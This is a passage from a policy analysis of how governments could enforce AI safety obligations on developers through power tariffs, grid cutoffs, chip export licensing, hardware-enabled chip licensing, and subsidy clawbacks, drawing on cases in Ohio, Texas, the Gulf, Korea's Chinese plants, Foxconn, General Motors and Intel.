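Utility Dive reports that new data centers larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they expect to need, even if they use less. According to the law firm Vorys, the contract allows up to four years for demand to build up, then runs for at least eight more. The fee for leaving early can equal three years of minimum charges. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* lists the percentages used to calculate payments during the build-up as 50, 65, 80 and 90.

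The Ohio commission would probably need a new state law to add a safety obligation to this tariff, because skipping a model test does not raise anyone else's electricity bill. The tariff's minimum payments could still make enforcement easier. If the state cut off a developer's power and the developer kept paying for its lines, other customers would not have to cover the cost, and officials would have one less reason to hesitate. The law should state that the charges continue during a cutoff, or the developer will argue that it owes nothing for power the state forbade it to use.

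Texas goes further by requiring large customers to accept interruptions. *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, is meant to support business, limit spending on infrastructure that might go unused and keep the grid reliable. Its connection standards normally apply to sites above 75 megawatts. Most customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their power use during firm load shed, when the grid operator orders blackouts to prevent a wider collapse.

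The first decision under this law on pairing a new data center with an existing power plant set strict terms. The data center company Crusoe, in partnership with Google, planned a 260-megawatt site beside a wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) explains that the state utility commission approved the plan in July 2026 on condition that the site can disconnect completely within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, without compensation. Crusoe objected that shutdowns this fast could damage servers and lose data, but the commission treated this as a commercial risk the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection.

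Crusoe transferred the project to another company, Ensign, during the proceedings, but the conditions attach to the physical assets and bind future owners. The owners must also return to the commission after three to five years, when it will decide whether to extend, change or end the conditions. A safety obligation would benefit from both features, since companies may sell the site and tests will become outdated.

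But the commission could not simply require model testing at that review, because the law allows it to impose conditions on these paired projects only "as necessary to maintain system reliability". Officials also could not lawfully declare a grid emergency to punish a developer.

City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives may have more freedom to impose conditions. Under the Texas law, the commission may not limit their authority to impose additional "electric service requirements" on large customers. But this only preserves whatever authority they already have, and a court might not regard a model test as an electric service requirement. A city that wants to require one should first ask the legislature for explicit authority.

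Texas also releases financial security in stages. Large customers can post money to show they intend to use the transmission capacity they request, and they get it back as their demand reaches agreed milestones and they sustain operations. The law requires the commission to decide when it may reassign reserved capacity. These terms discourage developers from reserving electricity they may never use. A legislature could add a safety check at each stage, but a grid operator could not do so on its own authority.

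### The federal orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or revise their rules for new customers of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not cover ERCOT. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026), the aims were to connect data centers faster, keep the grid reliable and prevent other customers from paying the data centers' costs.

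Some of the equipment and services FERC wants would also help enforce a safety condition. Large customers would pay for devices that let the utility disconnect them remotely. While the operator upgrades the grid, they could receive interim service that it can interrupt. Customers willing to limit their demand would install controls that keep it below an approved level.

FERC did not attach AI safety conditions to its orders. White & Case stresses that FERC declined to claim new authority over the connection of large customers, while Wilson and Li describe the orders as FERC's clearest statement yet of its jurisdiction. On either reading, FERC relies on its powers over transmission and wholesale prices, and states keep control of retail sales. FERC would probably need a new law from Congress to make electricity supply conditional on model testing. It also told grid operators not to disrupt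 contracts already under negotiation, so even its electrical requirements may miss some projects close to signing.

### A federal agency that can cut power over a policy condition

The closest precedent comes from the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), a federal agency that sells electricity, mostly from dams, to utilities and public bodies in western states. A 1992 law requires its customers to plan how they will meet future electricity needs. WAPA's *Integrated Resource Planning Guidelines* require a plan every five years and a progress report every year, though some small customers can submit a simpler plan.

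A customer that fails to submit an acceptable plan, or acts inconsistently with it, faces a 10 percent surcharge on its monthly power bill. The surcharge rises to 20 percent in the second year and 30 percent after that, according to the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw. After the first year, the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA) can instead reduce the customer's power by 10 percent. According to WAPA's archived page *Western's Energy Services Program*, customers have 30 days to show good faith, and the surcharge is delayed if they appeal.

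Congress specifically authorized these penalties in the statute (Justia, *sec. 7276b*), which requires WAPA to impose a surcharge or reduce a customer's power allocation unless the customer has made a good-faith effort. WAPA's rule in the Federal Register (1995) then put the penalties into the contracts that extended customers' long-term supply. WAPA therefore secured customers' agreement while they still wanted the extension, and kept the power to reduce deliveries later.

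The government could copy this sequence for AI safety by passing a law and then writing the duty and its penalty into each new supply contract. It could not copy the WAPA program directly, because a private data center would usually buy its electricity from a utility that is WAPA's customer. The utility would have to pass the duty on to the data center, as a leaseholder has to pass it on to tenants.

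WAPA's planning requirement is also much easier to enforce. Officials can see whether a plan has arrived, and the plans concern electricity, which the agency already manages. There is no well-known case of WAPA imposing a penalty. The threat may be enough to make customers comply, but planning may cost them so little that they would comply anyway, or officials may prefer to accept weak plans. The program therefore shows that Congress can attach a policy condition to continuing electricity supply, but offers little evidence on whether the penalty would deter a costly breach.

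The surcharge would probably be too small to deter a data center developer from a breach. A one-gigawatt campus running all year at $90 per megawatt-hour would spend about $788 million on electricity, and three years of WAPA's surcharges would add about $473 million. If the chance of detection and action were 30 percent, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss would be $142 million, far below the $400 million gain from breach. The developer could also end the surcharge by resuming its tests, and keep what it had already gained.

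Cutting a developer's one-gigawatt supply by 10 percent would hurt it more than a 30 percent surcharge. The lost power supports $1 billion a year in revenue at the lower of SemiAnalysis's two estimates, whereas the surcharge costs $237 million. This assumes the developer has no other electricity to replace what it loses.

### The Texas pause reached projects that were not yet connected

A government can demand a lot from data centers before it approves their grid connections. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to join the state's grid. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) stated that projects that failed to comply would be denied connection. Connection requests had reached about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, although developers will never build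 many of the proposed projects.

ERCOT stopped classifying large projects for connection studies and said it would not let large computing sites switch on until it had verified their information. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* (2026) explains that a separate questionnaire on water, tax incentives and community effects went to computing projects of 25 megawatts or more that had not yet switched on, but not to data centers already in operation.

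The pause also did not apply to data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, sites with their own power or sites outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). In *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, Kern (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two of eight buildings at a campus in Abilene opened around November 1, while the pause was still in force. Oracle had reported six buildings delivered by September but had not confirmed that the last two had opened.

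The threat seems to have made developers more cooperative. Abbott had justified the audit by pointing out that some data centers had not answered an earlier mandatory state survey of water and power use. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by December 3, developers had answered for 95 percent of the projects in the new audit. ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to voluntarily let it publish their answers, but only six projects had signaled that they were willing.

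The comparison is imperfect because developers have more to lose by publishing an answer than by giving it to ERCOT in confidence, and they also had reason to worry about what the legislature would do next. Still, it fits the theory that a company with a connection at stake will accept requests it might otherwise ignore. But answering a questionnaire is much less of a burden than delaying a model's release, so the same threat might not secure a demanding safety obligation.

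Texas gave up part of its leverage before it had the audit's results. In September, Abbott also told the environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the agency resumed normal reviews in November, after his office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering the information. ERCOT did not plan to present its findings until December 10. Abbott had meanwhile lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to pause approvals again until the legislature passed new laws.

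A governor who wanted safety obligations could use such a pause to get developers to sign an agreement before they connect. The agreement would need a penalty that still applies after connection, because a pause would no longer affect the developer, just as Abbott's did not affect data centers that were already operating.

### On-site power plants weaken the threat

When connection becomes slower or comes with more conditions, developers have a stronger reason to avoid the grid. The day after Abbott announced the audit, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Mondaq, 2026), an article by lawyers, advised developers in a hurry to consider options that do not depend on ERCOT's process. Kern's examples of Texas projects going ahead include a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid.

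Developers can also combine grid power with their own generation. The site where Crusoe planned its 260-megawatt data center also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. If the owners could connect the data center to those turbines, an order to leave the grid would only require them to switch over and pay the difference in price. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute shutdown rule may encourage developers to install long-duration storage or build fully separate power systems.

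At Rabobank's prices, doing without the grid costs a one-gigawatt campus $44 million to $657 million a year. A cutoff would have to last about two to thirty years to reach the $1,333 million that the government needs in the running example. The Army's demand that developers build power plants on its bases therefore helps with the electricity shortage but weakens the threat of a later grid cutoff.

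A self-powered site still needs permits, such as the air permits that the environmental agency issues for gas plants, so Abbott's September order halting permits could reach projects that his grid audit missed. Two advocacy groups found that some data center construction permits were still going through despite the halt, and the agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. A construction permit is granted only once, so refusing new ones does not affect a plant that is already running.

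A law that covered only grid customers would give developers another reason to build their own power plants. The legislature could avoid this by applying the safety obligation to all large computing sites, whatever their source of power, and using grid access as one way to enforce it. It could also offer compliant developers something an on-site plant cannot easily provide, such as a faster connection or reliable backup from the grid.

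### Cutting everything off or refusing further megawatts

If a developer breaches a safety condition, officials could let the campus keep its current electricity but refuse any increase until the developer corrects the breach. Texas already has a connection option with a firm cap on the power a site may take from the grid. A version for AI safety would approve the first phase outright and make each later increase depend on compliance.

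Suppose a developer plans a 1,000-megawatt campus and has no on-site power. Each megawatt earns it $5 million a year in profit, half of SemiAnalysis's lower estimate of revenue. As before, the breach is worth $400 million and there is a 60 percent chance of detection. Officials who detect it have a 50 percent chance of ordering a full cutoff but, as with the option on adjoining land, a 90 percent chance of refusing further megawatts. Ignoring discounting, each sanction would have to last this long to deter the breach:

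| Megawatts running | Megawatts still to come | Full cutoff | Refusal of further megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 700 | 300 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 900 | 100 | 4 months | 18 months |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 months | No effect |

Refusing further megawatts works best while the campus is growing. The state loses little by refusing, since it can assign the unused capacity to another customer if the law allows. As with land released in phases, lenders for the first phase keep their security, but the developer needs protection from hold-up. The law should therefore limit the grounds for refusal.

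The example keeps the chance of a full cutoff at 50 percent, which is the only reason the cutoff looks stronger as the campus fills up. Officials are likely to become more reluctant to use it as more customers depend on the site. If the chance of cutting off the finished campus were only 10 percent, the cutoff would have to last 16 months.

After the last increase, the government therefore needs a smaller sanction it would be willing to use on a running site. One option is a cut like WAPA's 10 percent reduction, which officials could deepen in steps if the breach continued. The developer should get enough notice to save its work and shut down servers in order, since a safety penalty, unlike a grid emergency, rarely has to take effect within 30 minutes. If a model is too dangerous to keep running, the agency should order the developer to stop that model, because reducing the campus's electricity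 would let the developer choose which computers to turn off.

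## Chip license validity, staged shipments and revocation

A data center needs new chips throughout its life, so a government that licenses chips has repeated opportunities to check whether a developer is meeting its safety obligations. But US licenses cover exports, so they don't apply to most of the chips American developers buy.

### What the license covers

Export licenses apply to sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user or use within a foreign country. Nvidia's sales to an American developer for the Portsmouth campus in Ohio do none of these and need no export license, so officials could not use export licensing to stop deliveries after a safety breach.

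The chip export rules affect American developers only through their overseas sites, and they often exempt those sites. Before November 2026, exporting advanced chips required a license for about 40 countries, and for companies based in China and certain other countries wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule that month added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But chips for US-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the reports are monthly.

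Officials could make this exemption depend on a safety obligation, though they would probably have to show that the obligation served national security or foreign policy. A developer that disliked the terms could build at home or in an allied country where it needs no license. Covering domestic sites would require Congress to create a new license for buying or operating the chips.

### Four years of validity, but perhaps one day of leverage

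The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issues chip licenses under *Part 750* of its regulations. A license normally lasts four years, but the agency can extend it if, for example, a project takes longer. The license also limits the number of chips and their total value.

A chip license valid for four years may give the government leverage for much less time. If the license covers 100,000 chips and sets no schedule, the exporter can ship them all in the first month. The government would keep more leverage by issuing four licenses for 25,000 chips each, or by writing release dates into one license, so that each shipment worked like a tranche in the $3,000 million example.

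Officials have recently approved far fewer chips than companies wanted. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department authorized sales of more than 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, as Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Officials' conditions have covered more than who may use the chips, since one gave the US government 25 percent of the revenue.

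Nvidia later stopped shipping these chips to China, including those with approval. Licensing gives officials leverage only while the seller wants to ship the chips and the buyer wants them.

Several of the agency's standard rules would suit a safety obligation. The license holder must tell the other parties about any conditions that apply to them and, if the license requires it, get their written acknowledgment. Officials could use this to require a signature from the developer as well as from the company that owns the overseas building. If a company named on the license changes owners, the holder should apply for a new license. If the applicant lied about something important, such as the site's security, the license is void from the day it was issued. Any earlier shipments would then have been unlicensed, which could expose the applicant to penalties.

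### What revocation can stop

The Bureau of Industry and Security can change, suspend or revoke any license without notice and without having to prove a breach. When it revised the rule in 2011, it explained in the *Export Administration Regulations* that the power also covers exports that later affect a US interest, including a foreign policy interest.

This is a stronger power than most landlords have, and the agency keeps it after issuing a license. It also exposes the buyer to hold-up, because a company that has built a data center abroad could then lose its chip supply for reasons unrelated to its conduct. That risk gives the company a reason to buy as many chips as possible early on. As with a lease, listing the grounds for using the power in advance would reduce the company's fear of losing its supply.

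Revocation works on chips that have not yet arrived. The agency can stop a shipment at any stage, and if it is already on its way, can order the carrier to return it or unload it at a port. *Part 750* gives officials no similar power to collect chips from a working data center abroad, which they would need the host country's help to enter.

After the revocation, the owner would also lose any spare parts, software updates and technical help that require a license. These losses would take time to matter, because working chips usually won't fail right away and technicians can repair some servers with parts from others.

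### Samsung and SK Hynix: from standing permission to annual approval

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment. In 2020 SK Hynix agreed to buy a plant in Dalian from Intel for $9 billion. It took control shortly before the United States restricted equipment exports to advanced chip plants in China, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Much like Vernon's mine owner, the company then had a plant it could not move, but the pressure came from the government that controlled its supplies rather than from the host country.

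Washington at first exempted foreign-owned plants. In 2023 it expanded their status as "validated end users", which let suppliers ship most American equipment to them without individual licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended this status for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants, including Dalian, from December 31, 2025. The agency did not have to ask for public comment first, and it accused neither company of a violation in the notice. It expected the change to add about 1,000 license applications a year.

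Samsung and SK Hynix had 120 days to obtain licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) said the agency intended to let the companies run their existing plants but not expand or upgrade them. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that both companies then received approval for 2026. Their new licenses last a year and limit quantities.

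Under the replacement, each plant obtains one license through an American agent, then gives the license number and the relevant conditions to every supplier before that supplier ships (*New BIS License Type C79*, 2026). An overseas data center could hold a similar license, so that one safety obligation would cover chips, servers and spare parts from many suppliers.

By late 2026, SK Hynix was seeking licenses for equipment to fill an empty cleanroom at the Dalian plant, in addition to permission to maintain the plant. The company describes this as using existing space, while Washington sees a possible expansion or upgrade, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026).

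The company's American subsidiary, Solidigm, was also considering two plants in New York that would cost about $45 billion, and argued that it needed the revenue from Dalian to help pay for them. Its executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. At a meeting in late October, the official in charge of export controls still opposed the expansion, although the department had not formally refused it. The two sides were separately negotiating a license to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027. Solidigm said it had not decided to build anywhere.

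Annual approval has kept SK Hynix negotiating. But it also gives the company a regular chance to offer something in return, which officials who want factories in New York may find hard to refuse. A developer could make a similar offer when its safety obligation came up for review. The license should therefore specify which duties officials cannot waive in exchange for new investment.

The case is also weak evidence of whether officials would let a working plant run down, since they had promised from the start to keep the existing plants supplied. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both companies were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 even as future access became harder to predict. Whatever the companies' reasons, officials cannot withhold equipment that has already been installed.

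### The Gulf: from conditional licenses to a list of approved companies

The United States started with conditional approvals in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements overseen by the department's export control agency. The cap also gave the government future leverage, because a company planning a much larger data center would need another approval.

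The United States has since moved toward standing permission for chip exports to the UAE. A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, put the country in a more favorable export category and created a list of companies approved to receive advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified this partly by the UAE's commitments to protect American technology. The list includes several American AI companies and their subsidiaries, which can receive specified chips in the UAE without a license, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Other companies in the UAE can apply to be added to the list.

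The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. It imposed a new license requirement on advanced chips for the UAE but exempted transactions involving only approved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The July rule did not extend the same treatment to Saudi Arabia.

Approved companies still have to obey restrictions on particular users and uses, as Conventus Law points out. The agency could presumably also remove a company from the list, as it did with the Korean plants. But listed companies face no annual limit on quantity, so they can stock up before officials find a breach.

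Replacing licenses with an approved list can also cancel safety obligations by accident. Under *Part 750*, when chips no longer need a license, exporters and foreign buyers are released from conditions that applied only because of the license. The government can still punish earlier violations. Suppose a data center in the UAE received chips on condition that outside testers could examine its models. If its owner later joined the approved list, that condition could lapse while the chips were still running. To prevent this, officials should put the obligation in a separate contract as well as in the license.

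The Gulf conditions were meant mainly to protect the chips and keep them from reaching China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the American export rule that came closest to a model-security obligation. It controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights and, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025), required extensive security at certain overseas data centers from 2026. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including the control on weights.

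### A license requirement that returns when the use changes

One idea in the November rule could help with safety obligations: a data center that crosses the rule's computing threshold needs authorization even if its chips were installed earlier for another purpose, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule applies to overseas data centers that provide computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

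Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. Those that miss the deadline risk losing access to future exports.

A safety version could require new authorization before an overseas data center trained a model above a certain size or ran one that had failed a security test. This would restore legal control over chips already delivered. But the agency would need a way to find out how the chips were being used, and the details of a training run are harder to check than customer records. If the penalty is losing future exports, its strength also depends on how soon the site will need more chips.

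### How quickly a blocked refresh would hurt

Chips are the largest cost of an AI data center. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a one-gigawatt site cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion, or 58 to 70 percent, went to Nvidia. That year Amazon began writing off some servers over five years instead of six, citing the pace of AI development, and Meta chose five and a half years. With a five-year life, a one-gigawatt site would eventually spend around $7 billion a year on replacements.

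These are accounting lives, and a chip can keep running after its owner has written it off, so the effect of blocking replacements depends on what the owner does with the old chips. The table below uses an illustrative site that has been running long enough that it now replaces a fifth of its chips each year, measured by power use. Each year's new chips do 40 percent more computing per megawatt than the previous year's. If the owner keeps old chips running, 5 percent of those remaining fail each year.

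| What the owner does | Computing power lost after 2 years | After 4 years | Shortfall against a site with normal replacements after 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retires each chip at five years | 22% | 65% | 60% | 91% |
| Keeps old chips running until they fail | 10% | 19% | 54% | 79% |

In the first row, the site loses 40 percent of its chips, measured by power use, after two years but only 22 percent of its computing, because the oldest chips are the slowest. An owner that could not buy replacements would have little reason to retire working chips, so the second row is more realistic. The site still does most of its earlier work after four years, but it has fallen far behind a competitor that can buy new chips.

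A new campus that bought all its chips at once is even less exposed. It didn't plan to replace them in its first few years, so it loses only the chips that fail. The threat is therefore weakest just after the campus opens, when the developer may already want to relax its obligations.

Suppose a finished one-gigawatt campus abroad earns $5 billion a year in profit, as in the electricity example, and its profit falls in proportion to its computing power. If 5 percent of its chips fail each year, blocking replacements would take about three years and four months to cost the developer the $1,333 million needed to deter a breach, ignoring discounting. A complete power cutoff would take about three months. The loss from blocked replacements could be larger if customers left for faster competitors, or smaller if the developer rented computing in another country.

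Even a severe shortage of new chips might not stop a dangerous model from running. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. Refusing replacement chips is therefore better suited to slowing a developer's next model than to stopping one it has already trained.

### Chips that need renewed permission to run

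Officials would have much more leverage if installed chips stopped working without regular permission. In a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose building this into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could see the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor would have to install a firmware update regularly, such as every three months, and would block the chip if it missed one.

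A chip could require a valid operating license only for certain computations, such as training runs above a given size. After a breach, officials could refuse to renew the license for large training runs but let the chips keep serving hospitals, banks and other customers.

Blocking every chip would hurt the developer as much as cutting off the power, and a site with its own power plant could not avoid the block. If Congress required the blocking feature on chips sold in the United States, it would also apply to domestic sites, which export licenses don't cover.

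Nobody had built the full system when Petrie and colleagues published their study in April 2025. Some AI chips already had "confidential computing", which encrypts data inside the hardware and can confirm some details of the hardware's setup. Nvidia's version did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, although the company had suggested its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some form of their design could work, but they expected early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

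Tampering is the most obvious problem, because the developer would have the chips in its own building for years. The proposed enclosure would erase its secret keys if someone tried to open it, and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. An attacker might instead compromise devices during production. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. That might be enough to discourage a company from tampering with a whole data center, but stealing a model may require only one compromised device.

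A hacker who took over the renewal system, or an official who made a mistake, could stop many data centers at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that designed the second processor might hide a flaw in it and use the licensing mechanism to restrict another country's chips, so they favor designs that outsiders can inspect. Petrie and colleagues also consider an irrevocable list of permitted uses, which would protect owners against hold-up.

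Chipmakers have a commercial objection too. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. A foreign buyer would have good reason to pay less for a chip that the US government could turn off, or to look for another supplier. The amount of lost revenue is uncertain, but it would be smaller if the best alternative chips were much slower or if other countries required the same feature.

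Developers could also keep using chips without the feature. A software update could not add a sealed enclosure to the millions of AI chips already in use, and companies that expected a requirement could stockpile more chips without one. Barnett considers new production, which is concentrated in a few factories, much easier to track than chips already sold. The requirement would therefore have little effect at first, and more as old chips failed or became too slow to compete. A government that wanted to use the feature for enforcement in 2031 would have to require it several years earlier, before developers bought the chips they would still be using then.

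## Milestone payments, clawbacks and performance bonds

Using money to enforce conditions requires no new hardware, and a government can divide the money into as many payments as it likes. Some public benefits, such as grants and tax credits, are already money. When the benefit is land or a grid connection, the government can require the developer to put up its own money as security. In either case, the strength of the government's position depends largely on who holds the money when the developer breaks its promise.

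### Who has the money after a breach

The table starts with the instrument that normally leaves the government strongest.

| Instrument | Who has the money when a breach occurs | What the government has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after performance | The government | Refuse to pay |
| Escrow | A neutral agent, such as a bank, that keeps it until one side meets the conditions for receiving it | Show the agent that the developer has not met the conditions |
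| Performance bond | A bank or insurer that has promised to pay | Make a claim on the issuer |
| Parent guarantee | The developer's parent company | Demand payment, and sue if the parent refuses |
| Clawback | The developer, unless it has spent the money | Demand repayment, and sue if the developer refuses |

The order can change. For example, a guarantee from a very rich parent company can be worth more than a bond from a weak insurer.

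Withholding money is easier than recovering it, mainly because the developer then has to go to court to get paid. When the government demands repayment instead, the developer can usually keep the money while the case continues. If the case takes five years, repaying $1,333 million at the end would cost the developer only $828 million in today's value, at the 10 percent discount rate used earlier. The clawback would have to be about $2,147 million to deter as much as an immediate loss of $1,333 million.

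By then the developer may also have run out of money. Intel's 2024 subsidy agreement with the Commerce Department, *Exhibit 2.2*, required the company to immediately repay all the money it had received if it became insolvent. But a term like this only gives the government a claim, and secured lenders are usually paid first in a bankruptcy. The agreement also let the department deduct Intel's debts from any money it owed the company. This has some of the advantages of withholding payment, but only while the government still owes money.

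Politics can also make it hard to recover a payment. An official can withhold a payment by not approving it, but recovering one means taking money from a local employer, perhaps while it is already cutting jobs.

### Wisconsin had paid Foxconn little

In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits over 15 years. According to FOX6 News' *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*, Foxconn had to create 13,000 jobs and invest $10 billion to receive the full amount, but its plans for thousands of jobs never materialized.

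Wisconsin and Foxconn replaced the contract in April 2021. The state's economic development agency, WEDC, announced that Foxconn could earn up to $80 million over six years if it created 1,454 jobs and invested $672 million. The state put its savings at $2.77 billion, the full difference between the old and new maximums. It could save that much without suing because Foxconn earned credits only after it had hired and invested.

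The new contract works the same way. Foxconn needed at least 747 eligible employees at the end of 2021 to earn any credits for that year. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau reports that WEDC counted 768 and awarded $8.6 million in November 2022. The auditors checked how WEDC had verified the figures and found that it had followed the law and the contract. WEDC can also recover all the incentives it has paid if Foxconn defaults, so the clawback backs up the checks WEDC makes before paying.

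State and local governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on infrastructure for the project, and they could not withhold roads that were already built. The new contract kept existing protections for local governments' share of that spending.

Withholding Foxconn's credits did not produce the jobs. Wisconsin settled for about a ninth of the original number and dropped its requirements for what the company made. Similarly, a government that withholds payment when a company skips a model test keeps its money, but the untested model may already be in use.

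### Ohio recovered less than half from General Motors

Ohio had already given General Motors (GM) $60.3 million in tax credits under two agreements signed in 2008 when the company closed its Lordstown car plant in 2019. The closure came before GM's commitments ended, although accounts of those commitments differ. IndustryWeek's *GM Must Repay $28 Million to Ohio* (2020) says that GM had to create at least 200 jobs by 2010 and retain 3,700 through 2028. The Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Demands General Motors Pay Back $60 Million* says that GM had to operate the plant through 2028 and retain the jobs through 2040.

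Ohio at first sought all the money, according to The Business Journal's *Tax Authority Says GM Owes $28M for Violating Lordstown Agreement*. In September 2020 the Ohio Tax Credit Authority settled for a $28 million refund and $12 million of spending to support the surrounding area. GM had until the end of 2022 to pay, about three years after it closed the plant.

Postindustrial's *GM Must Repay $28 Million in Tax Breaks* suggests that the state accepted less because officials took into account the $2.3 billion battery plant that GM and a partner were building in Lordstown. The authority granted a new 15-year tax break for that plant at the same time. Ohio therefore still had something GM wanted, but it did not make the new tax break conditional on full repayment of the earlier ones.

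The refund came to 46 percent of the credits, or 66 percent with the local spending included. If the developer in the $3,000 million example expected to repay only 46 percent of what it owed, the government would need a clawback of about $2,872 million for the expected repayment to reach $1,333 million. That is nearly the full value of the benefits, even before allowing for delay.

Full repayment might not have changed GM's decision either. Bricker Graydon's *Ohio Attorney General pushes for GM to repay $60M in tax incentives* reports the state attorney general's claim that repayment would have cost GM 1 percent of its 2019 savings from closing the plant. That implies savings of about $6 billion, which looks high for one factory, and the attorney general was arguing for repayment. But even if the savings were a tenth of that, GM would have gained far more from closing the plant than it stood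 to repay. A clawback that only recovers the subsidy may therefore fail to deter a company that gains much more by breaking its promise.

### Intel's clawback survived, but its trigger changed

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidizes chip factories in the United States, and its clawback rules appear strict. *Semiconductor incentives*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Commerce to set target dates for each project and progressively recover up to the full award if the company misses them. The secretary can waive recovery for a delayed project only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause, and must notify Congress.

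Intel's award, signed in November 2024, provided up to $7.8 billion for projects in four states and $65 million for workforce training. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), the Commerce Department would reimburse Intel's costs as each project reached its milestones. The department could suspend payments or demand repayment after a serious breach. Intel also had to share unusually high profits from a project, up to 75 percent of the award it had received for that project.

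By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. The company and the Trump administration then agreed that the government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion without waiting for Intel to meet the milestones. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government would also provide $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a separate program to supply chips for national security. In return, the government would get up to 433.3 million Intel shares, a stake of 9.9 percent.

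Intel announced in a press release that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion "will be eliminated". The amendment that followed, attached to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27, deleted the profit-sharing, the milestones and the reporting requirements but kept the clawback for late completion. However, "completion" now meant only that Intel had spent $7.865 billion across all the projects. Intel certified that it had already spent this much, so the clawback had little or nothing left to apply to, even if some factories never opened.

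Other clawbacks still let the department demand repayment if Intel misuses the money, expands certain chipmaking in countries such as China, or works with restricted foreign entities on sensitive technology.

The amendment shows how officials can weaken a mandatory clawback without deleting it. The model clause for land leases requires public notice before an agency weakens a duty. The same rule should cover any change to how breach or completion is defined. The developer's own certificate should not be enough to prove either.

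Intel had spent billions on its factories before the deal, and according to its filing, the department was willing to permit the payments only in return for the shares. That resembles the hold-up of Vernon's investor, although Intel also got its money sooner and with fewer duties. The government stopped tying payments to milestones and so gave up its strongest means of making Intel finish the projects.

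The shares do little to replace that leverage. The government gets no board seat or right to information, and with some exceptions it must vote as Intel's board recommends. Owning shares could even make officials more hesitant to enforce a safety obligation, because delaying a developer's product might reduce the value of the government's stake.

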